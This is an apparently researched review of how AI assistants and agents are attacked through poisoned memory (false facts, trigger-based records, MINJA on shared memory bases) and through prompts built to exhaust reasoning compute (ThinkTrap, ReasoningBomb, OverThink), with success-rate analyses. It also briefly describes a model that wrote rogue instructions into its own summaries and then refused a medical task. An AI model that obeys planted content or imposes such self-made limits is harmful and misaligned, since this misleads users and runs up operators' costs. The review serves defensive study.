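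Dash and colleagues call the commands and the repetition strong-signal attacks, because the incoming text contains a pattern that a filter could detect. False facts, false precedents and hostile procedures are weak-signal attacks. They look like legitimate content, and the agent stores them because they seem worth keeping.

A filter can look for text that addresses an AI system or mentions its memory, and it has a fair chance of finding some of the commands hidden in web pages. An email announcing that a colleague has a new address contains no such text. In an attack that Torres and colleagues describe, the assistant stores the new address, and when the user later writes to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. People often send genuine emails of this kind, so the assistant cannot recognise the false one from its wording. It would have to check the address with the colleague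 or in the company directory.

In tests by Dash and colleagues, existing filters caught fewer weak-signal attacks. But these attacks are also less forceful, because they don't directly order the model to store the information and work only if the model selects it for storage. OpenClaw, which writes to memory more sparingly than HERMES, stored far fewer of the false facts.

The two groups overlap more than their names suggest. Dash and colleagues count repetition as a strong signal, but their instructions for generating test cases include a version in which each repeated claim blends into the surrounding prose. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) takes concealment further with an attack called EvoBreak, which leads an agent through several tasks and experiences that are each harmless on their own. The danger comes from their combination, so checking entries one at a time would miss it.

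Ordinary-looking text can also steer a model when no attacker is involved. *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, by the consultancy Convective, describes an OpenAI report in which an unreleased model occasionally wrote rogue instructions into its own compaction summaries during training. When the model continued from one such summary, it ignored the summary's instruction to disregard the developer's messages but obeyed a 30-word limit and a ban on using tools, and it returned a short refusal on a medical research task. OpenAI described the behaviour as extremely rare. The limit and the ban were instructions, so this was not strictly a weak-signal attack, but they resembled constraints that a real user might set.

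### From database access to a single document

An attacker could tamper with the memory bank M, the question q or the document d. Researchers on memory poisoning have studied these targets in roughly that order, and each has required less access than the one before.

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker can add a few records directly to M, so the attack skips the writing stage and concentrates on retrieval and use. Each record pairs a sample question with a harmful solution, and each question contains a trigger, a short piece of text the attacker chose. When a user's question contains the same trigger, the agent retrieves the hostile records and imitates them. In one example, an autonomous driving agent stops suddenly.

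The attacker finds the trigger by automated search. A good trigger gives the questions that contain it embeddings that are close together and far from those of ordinary questions, so that the hostile records are the nearest match. The search also favours triggers that read naturally and produce the intended harmful action. Questions without the trigger should still receive normal answers, which makes the hostile records hard to notice. Chen and colleagues report that the attack can work with one hostile record and a single-token trigger.

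This attack is hard to carry out in practice. The attacker needs write access to the store, which is plausible if an outside company hosts it or if the agent draws on a source that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They also need full access to an embedding model to search for the trigger, though Chen and colleagues found that triggers often transfer to other embedding models. Most importantly, the trigger has to appear in the victim's question. Ana is unlikely to type it by chance, so the attacker would have to place it in something she copies or asks the assistant to process.

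*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that does not require write access to the agent's memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only type questions and read the answers. The agent stores past questions with the reasoning that answered them, then retrieves the records most similar to a new question as examples to follow. All users share one memory bank, so one user's record can guide the agent's answer to another user.

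In a medical setting, the attacker wants the agent to answer questions about patient A with patient B's data. Asking about A alone will not produce that mistake, so the attacker adds a false explanation connecting the two patients to the question, and the agent repeats the connection at the start of its reasoning. User feedback helps determine which records the agent keeps, and the attacker, as the user, can approve the result. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation, while the earlier poisoned records help the agent reproduce the same reasoning.

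By the end, the memory bank contains ordinary-looking questions about patient A, paired with reasoning that leads to patient B. When a clinician later asks for A's prescription, the agent may retrieve these records and return B's prescription, even though the attacker has not touched the clinician's question. Dong and colleagues tested this on agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released several generations of newer models.

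MINJA depends on users sharing a memory bank. Torres and colleagues call the attack impractical because an attacker would need a person's credentials to reach that person's assistant. This objection holds for assistants that keep each user's memories separate, but many workplaces use assistants with shared memory. Wang and colleagues cite Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds a shared memory of it. A colleague, or someone who has taken over a colleague's account, could use that memory to influence the agent's answers to the whole group.

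Attacking a shared memory bank may also be harder than Dong and colleagues assumed. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) points out that deployed systems accumulate many legitimate records. A hostile record about patient A then has to compete with them.

Several studies from 2026 assume an attacker who controls only content that the system reads. Pulipaka and colleagues assume someone who can alter a document, web page or email but cannot read the memory bank, see the system prompt or take part in the later conversation. Dash and colleagues make similar assumptions and explicitly exclude shared memory. The attacker does not need an account on the victim's system, so separating users' memories does not stop this attack.

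Attackers need the assistant to read the document, but sending an email may be enough. In the office that Torres and colleagues model, the assistant monitors the inbox and processes messages as they arrive, so Ana would not have to open anything. An insider, such as an employee or a supplier, can more easily write a convincing false fact because they can refer to real colleagues and current projects, while an outsider has to rely on company websites and professional networking pages.

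Zang and colleagues assume that the attacker who writes the document knows the general subject of a future question but never interacts with the victim's system. To compensate, the attacker builds local copies of likely memory systems, fills them with harmless memories on the same subject and revises the text until it passes all three stages there. Ana's assistant may still use a different writer or retriever from those copies. Repeating the text cannot always make up for this. Torres and colleagues note that an earlier web-page attack needed the agent to store the same payload hundreds of times, which would fail if the memory system removed duplicates.

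Attackers outside the laboratory can use more than one of these models. Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers found companies trying to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. Some hid instructions in documents. Another method was to persuade users to paste in a prompt. Others put a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, which opened the user's assistant and submitted a prompt written by the company. That prompt arrives as q, from the user's own account, although the user only clicked a button. A defence that treats documents as untrusted but accepts whatever the user appears to have typed would not stop it.

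## How often does memory poisoning work in tests?

Published success rates for memory poisoning range from almost zero to 99.8%, partly because researchers measure different things. Some report how often an assistant stores a false memory, while others count only attempts that change its behaviour in a later session. The rest of the variation depends on the model, how freely the application writes and loads memories, and whether the user's later question relates to the planted memory.

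### How often assistants store a false memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested six models on 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory that an attacker wants the assistant to store. The documents came from 15 kinds of source, including news articles, court cases, patents and computer code. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the user's tastes, beliefs or circumstances, such as a preference for Pepsi over Coca-Cola or a $47,000 credit card debt. The researchers call these behaviour goals because they affect how the assistant talks to the user. The other 200 false memories were meant to change an agent's actions. One claimed that the user wants finished job-offer letters to leave out a clause on liability for protective equipment.

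To write the one hostile passage they used throughout, the researchers had Kimi K2.5 propose wordings and explain why they failed, with GLM-4.7-Flash standing in for the victim. They narrowed 30 promising versions down to one by trying them on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, an LLM judge counted a write as successful only if the stored text kept the attacker's meaning. The write rates were:

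| Model | Behaviour goals, memory tool | Behaviour goals, separate manager | Agent actions, memory tool | Agent actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

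OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since then. All six models stored more when they controlled the memory tool themselves than when a separate manager decided what to keep. With the tool, they stored fewer memories aimed at actions than memories aimed at behaviour. Pulipaka and colleagues think this suggests that memories aimed at actions are harder to plant. But they tuned the passage using only examples with behaviour goals, so it may have suited those goals better.

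Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out for its resistance, especially to memories meant to influence agent actions. It often openly refused to save the memory, whereas the other models, when an attack failed, more often ignored the passage. Training probably explains some of this, because Claude kept resisting action memories in more permissive applications.

The results also depend on the application. Pulipaka and colleagues imitated each provider's setup, including how it presents documents to the model and where it separates trusted from untrusted text. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in the setup modelled on OpenAI's and less in those modelled on Anthropic's and Google's, so the 99.8% figure applies to GPT-5.5 in only one kind of application. The imitations are imperfect, since some rely on leaked or reconstructed system prompts.

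Wording matters even more for some models. An older attack, included for comparison, puts the false memory into a fake user review at the end of the document. With a memory tool and behaviour goals, GPT-5.5 stored only 4.2% of these false memories, while DeepSeek V4-Pro stored 79.0%. Testing only the fake review would have made GPT-5.5 look nearly immune.

Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 attacks by hand on live products, through the ordinary web interfaces. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of them, and Kimi stored it in 22. The researchers had picked these attacks from those that had already succeeded in the main experiment, so the results show that an attack that works in the imitation usually works on the real product too. They don't contradict the low figures for Claude or mean that a new attack on it has a 96% chance of success.

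Torres and colleagues report an average write rate of about 98%, mostly because the agents they tested had few ways to refuse. They adapted five published memory designs (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to handle email and calendar invitations in a simulated office. Each design ran on four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash) and started with memories of an ordinary five-day working week. They then sent hostile messages in 16 scenarios and repeated each scenario five times.

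Most of these designs stored every hostile message. Only Mem0 and ExpeL stored less than 100%, because they transform incoming text before saving it and sometimes lose the harmful part. An assistant that saves every email will save the attacker's email too, however clumsy it is. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that such designs need a filter, but not much evidence of how persuasive the attack was.

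### What happens in the later session

To measure retrieval and use, Pulipaka and colleagues supplied the false memories themselves instead of relying on each model to store them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had stored so few of the action memories that its later results would have been mostly noise. They mixed 400 of the false memories, half of each kind, with harmless ones and opened a new session without the original document. For behaviour goals, the session was a conversation of three to six turns. For agent actions, it was a task in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw.

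Half of the later requests were related to the false memory and half were not. A separate model chose which memories to load. For related requests, it retrieved the false memory in 90–95% of behaviour sessions and 94–98% of action sessions. For unrelated requests, it did so in 3–8% of behaviour sessions and 13–18% of action sessions. If someone has planted a false airline preference in Ana's assistant, it will probably be retrieved when she books a flight, but probably not when she asks for help with a budget.

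The use of retrieved memories followed the same pattern. When the later request was related, between 42% (GPT-5.4) and 85% (DeepSeek V4-Pro) of retrieved memories influenced conversations, and between 60% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 89% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) influenced agent actions. When the request was unrelated, the share never exceeded 6% in conversations or 17% in agent tasks. Many of these figures have a margin of error of seven to ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

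The study's detailed results show that the 60–89% range measures how often agents used injected memories that had already reached the model. It leaves out every attempt that failed at the writing or retrieval stage. The range is easy to misread because the study's introduction describes it as how often agents retrieve injected memories.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested the whole attack, from hostile document to changed behaviour. When the later request was related, the attack succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of attempts for behaviour goals and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model. When the later request was unrelated, the success rates were at most 1.0% and 5.0%, respectively.

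Multiplying the separate rates gives a rough idea of where each model loses the poison. For behaviour goals with a memory tool and a related request, the calculation for two of the models is:

GPT-5.5: 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 50%

Claude Sonnet 4.6: 0.642 × 0.91 × 0.69 ≈ 40%

The two models differ by 36 percentage points in how often they store false memories but by only about 10 in how often the whole attack succeeds, because Claude was more likely to use the false memories that reached it. For agent actions, the attack's success rate against Claude is 0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60, or about 4%. The rate is that low almost entirely because Claude refuses to store the memory.

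These products are only estimates, because the later rates come from the same set of planted memories for every model, including some that a given model might never have stored. For GPT-5.4 on agent actions, the same multiplication gives 79%, well above the highest end-to-end rate the study reports.

In Torres and colleagues' tests of office agents, many attacks also failed after the writing stage. Agents using GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash retrieved the poison in 79–100% of cases. With Mem0 and ExpeL, retrieval rates were lower on the other two models, as low as 57% on Gemini and 65% on Llama, because those models made more mistakes when turning the email into a memory, so the memory matched the later request less well.

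On average, the planted text changed what the agent did about 60% of the time. Torres and colleagues describe this as activation after retrieval, so the rate over the whole chain may be lower. ExpeL was the least affected, at 28–63% depending on the model. It stores records of past attempts at a task, and the model seems to treat these as optional examples.

A low attack success rate can mean that an agent is bad at its task rather than safe. MemoryOS running on Llama acted on the poisoned memory only 42% of the time, but it also struggled with the legitimate part of the task, requesting information it didn't need or calling the wrong tool. An agent that can't send an email properly will also fail to send one to the attacker. Small, cheap models are common in this research, and some of their apparent resistance may come from such failures.

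The same researchers also sent the agents a standard prompt injection, which is designed to take effect immediately. The agents stored it about as often as the text designed for memory, but it changed their behaviour in the later session in only 0–16.7% of cases, mainly because they seldom retrieved it. Stored hostile text is therefore of little use to an attacker unless it also resembles something the user will ask about.

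### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using the same model for both. The model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model older than most of those above. Their benchmark, MPBench, contains 3,240 test cases covering tasks such as browsing, email, calendars and running scripts. After a session in which the agent encountered the hostile text, a judge model checked whether the attacker's instruction was in the memory store. The researchers then made a related request in a new session to see whether the stored instruction influenced the agent.

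HERMES, which writes to memory more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, stored the poison in 66.67% of cases on average, compared with 34.25% for OpenClaw. Once stored, the poison later influenced HERMES in 64.70% of cases and OpenClaw in 17.40%. This influence rate covers both retrieval and use, so multiplying it by the write rate gives the end-to-end rate for each class of attack. For an explicit command planted in OpenClaw, the end-to-end rate is 0.1825 × 0.4423, or 8.1%.

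| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: later influence | OpenClaw: end to end | HERMES: stored | HERMES: later influence | HERMES: end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition before compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
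| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Hostile procedure | not applicable | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

HERMES stores about twice as much poison as OpenClaw, but an attack on HERMES is about eight times as likely to succeed from start to finish. The last class applies only to HERMES because OpenClaw cannot save procedures in this way. That class doesn't explain the gap between the two systems, since leaving it out raises the HERMES average slightly, to 44.0%.

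Ranking the attacks by write rate alone would also be misleading. On OpenClaw, conditional commands entered memory nearly four times as often as explicit commands, but the two had almost the same overall success rate because explicit commands had much more influence once stored.

Dash and colleagues also report a 50.46% write rate and a 41.05% rate of later influence, averaged across the two agents. Multiplying these gives about 21%, which is far from the result for either agent. The averages for each agent also weight every attack class equally, although a real attacker can choose the class. An attacker who knew the target was HERMES could use a conditional command and expect about 70% success, while the best choice against OpenClaw reaches only about 9%.

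OpenClaw seldom looks at its memory, so it will miss true entries as well as poisoned ones. Dash and colleagues note that writing broadly to memory and loading it automatically help an agent with long tasks. Their success rates don't measure how much useful work is lost by making OpenClaw harder to poison.

The test is artificial in ways that could make its figures too high or too low. In the email, Slack and web cases, the test gives the agent the hostile text directly, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. An ordinary email has no such warning, so real agents might be easier to fool. But every test case also guarantees that the agent sees the hostile text, which an outside attacker can't do. Other models might also behave differently from GPT-OSS-120B inside the same two agents.

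### Competition from true memories

Researchers often test an attack on an empty or nearly empty memory bank, where a malicious record competes with few others. In MINJA, an ordinary user poisons a shared memory by asking questions. Dong and colleagues reported write rates above 95% and attack success above 70% on most datasets. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* re-tested MINJA in January 2026 with some legitimate records already in memory.

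The re-test used a hospital-records agent and one pair of patients. The attacker again wanted questions about patient A to return patient B's data, and the researchers wrote 50 variants of the hostile text. With an empty memory bank, two hostile questions and three retrieved memories, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B.

They then added six honest memories: four general medical queries and two ordinary questions about patient A with correct answers. The attack's success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and to zero on Llama. Doubling the number of hostile questions from two to four made no significant difference.

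The agent's memory search explains most of the result. It ranks past questions by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. A new question about patient A is a few edits away from an ordinary earlier question about A. The poisoned record also contains patient B's number and a false explanation, so it is further away and tends to rank outside the top three, which are the only records the agent retrieves.

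The attack succeeded more often when the agent retrieved more memories. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate rose to 20% with five retrieved memories and 38% with ten. On Llama, it was 13% with five and 27% with ten. A developer who increases the number of retrieved memories to make an assistant better informed may therefore make it easier to poison.

The re-test's researchers argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be much harder to attack. That is plausible but does not follow from size alone. The hostile record competes only with records similar to the question, so a patient with a long history of similar queries gets more protection than a newly admitted one. The experiment was also small. Fifty attempts cannot produce a rate of 6.67%, so at least one condition probably had fewer runs. Both models were already old at the time.

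A larger test from September 2026 shows that filling a memory bank with harmless entries does not reliably prevent poisoning. Zang and colleagues loaded each system with 1,000 harmless memories, including the correct answers to the questions they would later ask. They ran 300 tasks on 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, with GPT-5.4 as the model and five retrieved memories. They adapted MINJA to deliver its text through outside content instead of a user's questions. The adapted attack still succeeded end to end in 48.2% of attempts on average.

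Legitimate memories nearly stopped MINJA in one test, but it still worked about half the time in the other, so developers can't assume that an assistant is safe because it has accumulated many legitimate memories. The tests differ in model, delivery, number of retrieved memories and search method, so it's impossible to say which difference mattered most.

Other attacks succeeded less often in this test than in their original studies. When Zang and colleagues ran the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues on Mem0, a separate memory manager, it had write rates of 34–43% and end-to-end rates of 31–39%, depending on the agent framework. In the original study, GPT-5.4 with a separate manager stored 80.4% of the behaviour goals and 61.5% of the action goals. The attack by Torres and colleagues had write rates of 34–38% and end-to-end rates of 27–31% on Mem0.

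These lower figures may be closer to what an attacker would achieve against an unfamiliar system, but they don't come from a neutral test either. Zang and colleagues were comparing older attacks with their own, which averaged 73.4% end to end, and researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method. The attack goals and delivery also differed, with the hostile text arriving in a tool result that contained three items.

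In a control test with no poison in memory, the agents did what the attacker wanted in only 0.35% of cases, so nearly all of the 73.4% must come from the attack. In a further comparison using one memory system and one framework, the attack succeeded in 73–83% of attempts across five models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI has since released newer models, and these results don't establish how those would behave.

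A model can also receive a false memory but rely on better evidence instead. In a student project with a simulated finance assistant, the attacker wrote false entries, such as a wrong rent figure, directly into memory. The assistant, which ran on the small and fairly old Qwen2.5-7B, retrieved the false entry among its top five memories in 96.5% of 600 trials, but gave the false answer in only 53 of the 600 (8.8%).

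In about half of the trials, the assistant also saw part of the user's account ledger. The attack worked in 6.8% of those trials and in 10.7% of the trials without the ledger. The ledger helped, but the success rate was low even without it, so the user's profile and the true memories probably prevented many of the attacks from working. In a separate test with 18 questions per condition, the assistant used the false value five times when it could choose whether to look up the facts and once when the researchers forced it to look them up. That test was too small to give a precise estimate.

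The finance assistant could check claims about its user's rent against its other records, which many assistants can't do. Ana's assistant could also check a claim about her €180 hotel limit against her firm's travel policy. But if it had no other record of who handles emergency bookings, it would have much more trouble checking a claim that a certain company does. Tests with checkable facts probably underestimate the danger of claims like this, while tests with an empty memory bank overestimate the danger of other claims.

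### What a success rate measures

A success rate measures how often an attack passes particular stages in a particular system, once the hostile text has reached the assistant. None of these experiments estimates what share of the pages and emails people give their assistants contains hostile text. A 43% success rate in MPBench therefore does not mean that 43% of HERMES users are at risk, or that Ana has a 43% chance of being successfully attacked when she opens a web page.

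The abbreviation AUR can mislead because two papers use it for different measures. Pulipaka and colleagues report an "adversarial usage rate", which is a share of the memories that reached the model, while Zang and colleagues report an "attack utilization rate", which is a share of all attempts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, a usage rate of 60% on agent actions corresponds to roughly 4% of attempts once its refusals to store the memory are included.

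The high end-to-end rates also assume that the user later asks a related question. If the user never travels, a false memory about travel may stay in the assistant for years without harm. This matters less to an attacker who places the same text on a popular page, because some of the people who read it with an assistant will later ask a related question.

Repetition can turn a low rate into a serious risk. Suppose each attempt against an assistant has a 5% chance of succeeding and the attacker sends 20 different emails. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

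1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Real attempts are not fully independent, since an assistant that ignores one email will often ignore a similar one. But the attacker can vary the wording, and sending another email takes almost no effort.

Most of these experiments also test one planted claim at a time, so they would miss an attack that spreads its influence over several records that each look harmless. *MemIncept* (ICML 2026) describes such an attack. Together, its records steered agents about as well as openly hostile records did, and much better than a single harmless-looking record could.

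LLM judges decide most of these outcomes because reading thousands of conversations by hand would take too long, but this adds some uncertainty. When Pulipaka and colleagues compared their judge with human reviewers, the two agreed on 97.5% of agent actions. They agreed less often on conversations, where it is harder to tell whether a false memory has influenced an answer, so the 41.0–73.9% range for behaviour goals is approximate.

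Finally, a success rate gives every successful attack the same weight, whether it makes an assistant recommend the wrong soft drink or makes an agent delete a liability clause from a contract. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored nearly two-thirds of the behaviour goals but only 6.5% of the action goals, and the second figure matters more to a company deciding whether to let an agent edit its contracts.

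## How can a single request exhaust a model?

An attacker can do damage by making an assistant's answers take a lot of computation to produce, even if every answer is correct. A 20-token prompt can make a model write thousands of tokens, and the server has to do separate work for each one. Security engineers call this denial of service when it makes a system unavailable or too slow for its legitimate users, and denial of wallet when the service keeps running but its operator's bill rises to a harmful level.

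### A few requests instead of a flood

In a traditional denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a network with traffic, often from thousands of hijacked computers. Each request takes little computation to handle, so the attacker has to send a very large number. Operators can limit how many requests each user may send. A limit of ten a minute prevents flooding from one account, but it doesn't limit the work each request causes.

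With an LLM, a single request can take minutes to answer, and its KV cache occupies GPU memory the whole time. On average,

answers in progress = requests per minute × minutes per answer

An attacker can take up more memory without exceeding a rate limit by sending requests that take longer to answer. At ten requests a minute, an average of 0.5 requests are in progress at once if each takes three seconds, but 40 are in progress if each takes four minutes. All 40 hold memory that other users' requests need.

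Researchers knew of this weakness before chatbots became popular. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the "sponge examples" of 2021, inputs designed to use as much energy and time as possible, which slowed real translation services by up to 6,000 times. Engorgio, an attack from 2025, applied the idea to LLMs. A model stops writing when it produces a special end token, and Engorgio searches for prompts that make this token unlikely, so the answer continues towards the limit of the context window. The search needs access to the model's internals, which commercial providers keep private.

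### Reasoning that the user never sees

Reasoning models are easier targets because they choose how long to think. Asked for the capital of Portugal, an ordinary model has little reason to write more than a sentence, while a reasoning model may write pages of hidden text before the same sentence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, approximate the cost of a request as

C ≈ κ (L_in + L_rp + L_out)

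where L_in is the number of input tokens, L_rp the number of reasoning tokens, L_out the number of tokens in the final answer and κ the cost per token. The attacker controls only the input directly but chooses it to make L_rp as large as possible. The formula treats all tokens alike, so it understates the cost of long reasoning, since output costs more than input and later tokens cost more than early ones.

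Who pays for a long answer depends on how the service charges. An attacker who buys tokens at the usual rate pays for it. On a fixed-fee subscription, the provider bears the extra cost. A company that offers a free assistant on its website pays for whatever a stranger makes it generate. At GPT-6 Astra's list prices, processing a 60-token question costs $0.0006, while generating a 17,000-token answer costs $0.85.

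### ThinkTrap's search for long answers

Outsiders who attack a commercial model can only send text and see how much comes back. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, showed that this is enough to find prompts that produce very long answers. Changing one token in a prompt can alter the answer completely, so an attacker who swaps tokens at random learns little about what to try next. ThinkTrap searches over numbers instead. Each candidate is a list z of 20 numbers, which a fixed random matrix A expands into embeddings for a 20-token prompt:

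E = Az

The program replaces each embedding with the nearest token in an open model's vocabulary, sends the resulting text to the target and records the length of the answer. After testing a batch of candidates, it draws the next batch from values of z similar to those that produced the longest answers.

Li and colleagues capped answers at 4,096 tokens and searched for prompts that would reach the cap on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model they call GPT-o4. The companies behind these three have since released newer models. A search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to find such a prompt for four of the eight models, and the others needed up to 100,000. The search cost about $0.10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and $0.44 for GPT-o4. But prompts found for one model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models, so an attacker would have to repeat the search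 for each target.

### The test on a running service

To measure the effect on other users, Li and colleagues attacked their own service. It used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further on output from R1, and it allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. The service ran on four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, which are gaming graphics cards from 2018. They sent it 100 attack prompts at ten a minute.

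Waiting times rose steadily for the first 40 prompts, which suggests that each answer took about four minutes and that around 40 were then in progress. A model of this size stores about 128 KiB of keys and values per token, so 40 answers of 4,096 tokens would need 20 GiB. The four cards have 44 GB in total, and the model takes up much of that. After 80 prompts, memory use on the busiest card had doubled from about 4 GB to 8 GB, and many requests failed or timed out.

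In the best-known result, throughput fell to about 1% of its normal level, and the first token took up to 100 times longer to arrive. Li and colleagues gave the attack rate as 5–10 requests a minute when they presented the work at the Network and Distributed System Security (NDSS) Symposium in February 2026. It is unclear which machine produced these figures. The paper's introduction attributes them to a server with 16 Ascend processors, Huawei's AI chips, at five requests a minute, but the detailed evaluation describes the four gaming cards at ten.

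The researchers also tested caps on answer length. The gaming-card server stayed stable with a cap of 128 tokens but slowed down significantly at 256, and a cap of 1,024 was hardly better than none. They conclude that caps are a poor defence, since 128 tokens is too short for most uses. However, ten 256-token answers a minute amount to only about 43 tokens a second. Ten ordinary users each asking for a couple of paragraphs a minute would create the same load, so a server that struggles with it needs more capacity even without an attack.

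A separate test ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a stronger machine, with eight 64 GB Ascend 910B processors, and served requests in order of arrival. At ten attack prompts a minute, the service collapsed after a few tens of prompts, even with a filter that stopped repetitive answers. A scheduler that let each request generate 1,024 tokens before sending it to the back of the queue kept the service running, though legitimate long answers took longer. The attack therefore also works on hardware more powerful than old gaming cards, and how a server schedules requests can matter as much as its size.

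### ReasoningBomb's short puzzles

ThinkTrap's search slows down as it succeeds, because it must wait for each long answer to finish. Liu and colleagues argue that a practical attack needs to avoid this. They set out three requirements:

- Amplification: a short prompt must produce a very long answer.
- Stealth: the prompt and the answer must look like normal use.
- Optimisability: the attacker must be able to score candidate prompts quickly, however long their answers would be.

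Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write puzzles that would make other models reason at length. Separate versions first learned from 100 examples to keep the puzzles within 128, 256 or 512 tokens. Each version then wrote puzzles in groups of eight. Each puzzle received a score, and training adjusted the model towards the kinds that scored well. The score came mainly from a small neural network that used the internal state of an open 32-billion-parameter model to predict how long that model would reason. A prediction took about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with up to 191 seconds to generate a full answer.

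The score also rewarded variety, because early versions kept producing the same puzzle. A penalty for moving too far from the original model kept the language natural. Liu and colleagues then tested the puzzles on ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3, all of which now have successors.

| Prompts | Average input tokens | Average tokens generated | Output divided by input |
|---|---|---|---|
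| Questions from a 2024 US mathematics contest (AIME) | about 123 | 11,926 | 97 |
| Puzzles from Qwen3-8B without the training | 270 | 13,904 | 51 |
| ReasoningBomb, 128-token limit | 60 | 17,096 | 287 |
| ReasoningBomb, 256-token limit | 181 | 18,759 | 104 |

The widely quoted figure of 286.7 is the ratio of output to input, not of the compute a task uses under attack to what it uses without one. An ordinary contest question has a ratio of 97 with no attack. The ratio is also higher for very short prompts, even though input takes little compute, so the 256-token version scores much lower while generating more text. That version generated about 16 times as many tokens as simple factual questions, but only 35% more than puzzles written by the same small model without the special training, so most of the effect comes from asking hard questions.

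That also makes the attack difficult to detect. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unusual text with GPT-4o as a judge of whether a prompt was trying to cause excessive reasoning. Together they caught all the Engorgio prompts, which are gibberish, but only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb's. Adding a judge that read the first 2,000 tokens of each answer raised this to 1.6%. The same combination flagged 1.1% of the contest questions, so it hardly distinguished attacks from legitimate problems, since the text of a well-written puzzle doesn't reveal whether its sender wants the answer.

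In a simulation of a server with eight A100 GPUs, one in ten requests was malicious. With a cap of 32K tokens per answer, the malicious requests took 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of legitimate requests served fell from 8.52 to 4.28 a minute. With a 4K cap, the malicious requests took 27.4% of the computing time. The simulated server handled one request at a time, whereas real servers process many together. The legitimate requests were all simple factual questions, and the attack's share of the computing time would have been smaller if some had been harder.

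Other attacks lengthen reasoning in different ways. Wang and colleagues swapped premises and questions between mathematics problems until the problems no longer made sense, and the model's answers became up to 26.1 times as long. *From Role Prompt to Infinite Thinking* (2026), as its title suggests, gives the model a role to play, and it reports tests on five models.

### A costly problem in a web page

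An attacker can also make someone else send the expensive request. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025), in *OverThink*, place a demanding problem in a web page, a document or a code repository. When Ana asks her assistant about a conference and it retrieves the altered page, her own question triggers the attack. This is indirect prompt injection, but the attacker wants the answer to stay correct so that nobody investigates. If R(q, z) is the number of reasoning tokens for a question q with a page z, the attacker looks for an altered page z* such that

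R(q, z*) ≫ R(q, z)

while the answer remains about the same. Ana may notice a delay, and her employer pays for the extra tokens. *Chatter Attack*, a later study, describes another route in which an untrustworthy service that relays requests to the model alters them on the way, according to *Chatter Attack* (2026).

Reasoning models can use more tokens on a puzzle than on problems that people find harder. Three early reasoning models used an average of 21,080 reasoning tokens on a Sudoku puzzle and 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models keep reasoning when a task has many small steps they can check. The planted text also gives the model a plausible reason to solve the problem and a way to use the result that the user is unlikely to notice.

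On OpenAI's o1, the attack increased reasoning from 570 to 7,150 tokens for questions about current facts, a factor of 13. For simpler questions about short passages, reasoning rose from 160 to 7,440 tokens, a factor of 46. The planted problem added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the difference between the factors mostly reflects how little reasoning the simpler questions needed originally. Accuracy did not fall. On GPT-5, a problem tailored to the page increased reasoning by a factor of 27.7.

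The total cost grows by a smaller factor than the number of reasoning tokens, because the operator already pays for the page and the answer. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the attack would raise the cost of o1's token counts from about $0.10 to $0.44 for the current-facts questions, a factor of about 4, and from $0.011 to $0.38 for the short passages, a factor of 34. The relative increase is therefore largest for assistants that normally do very little work per question.

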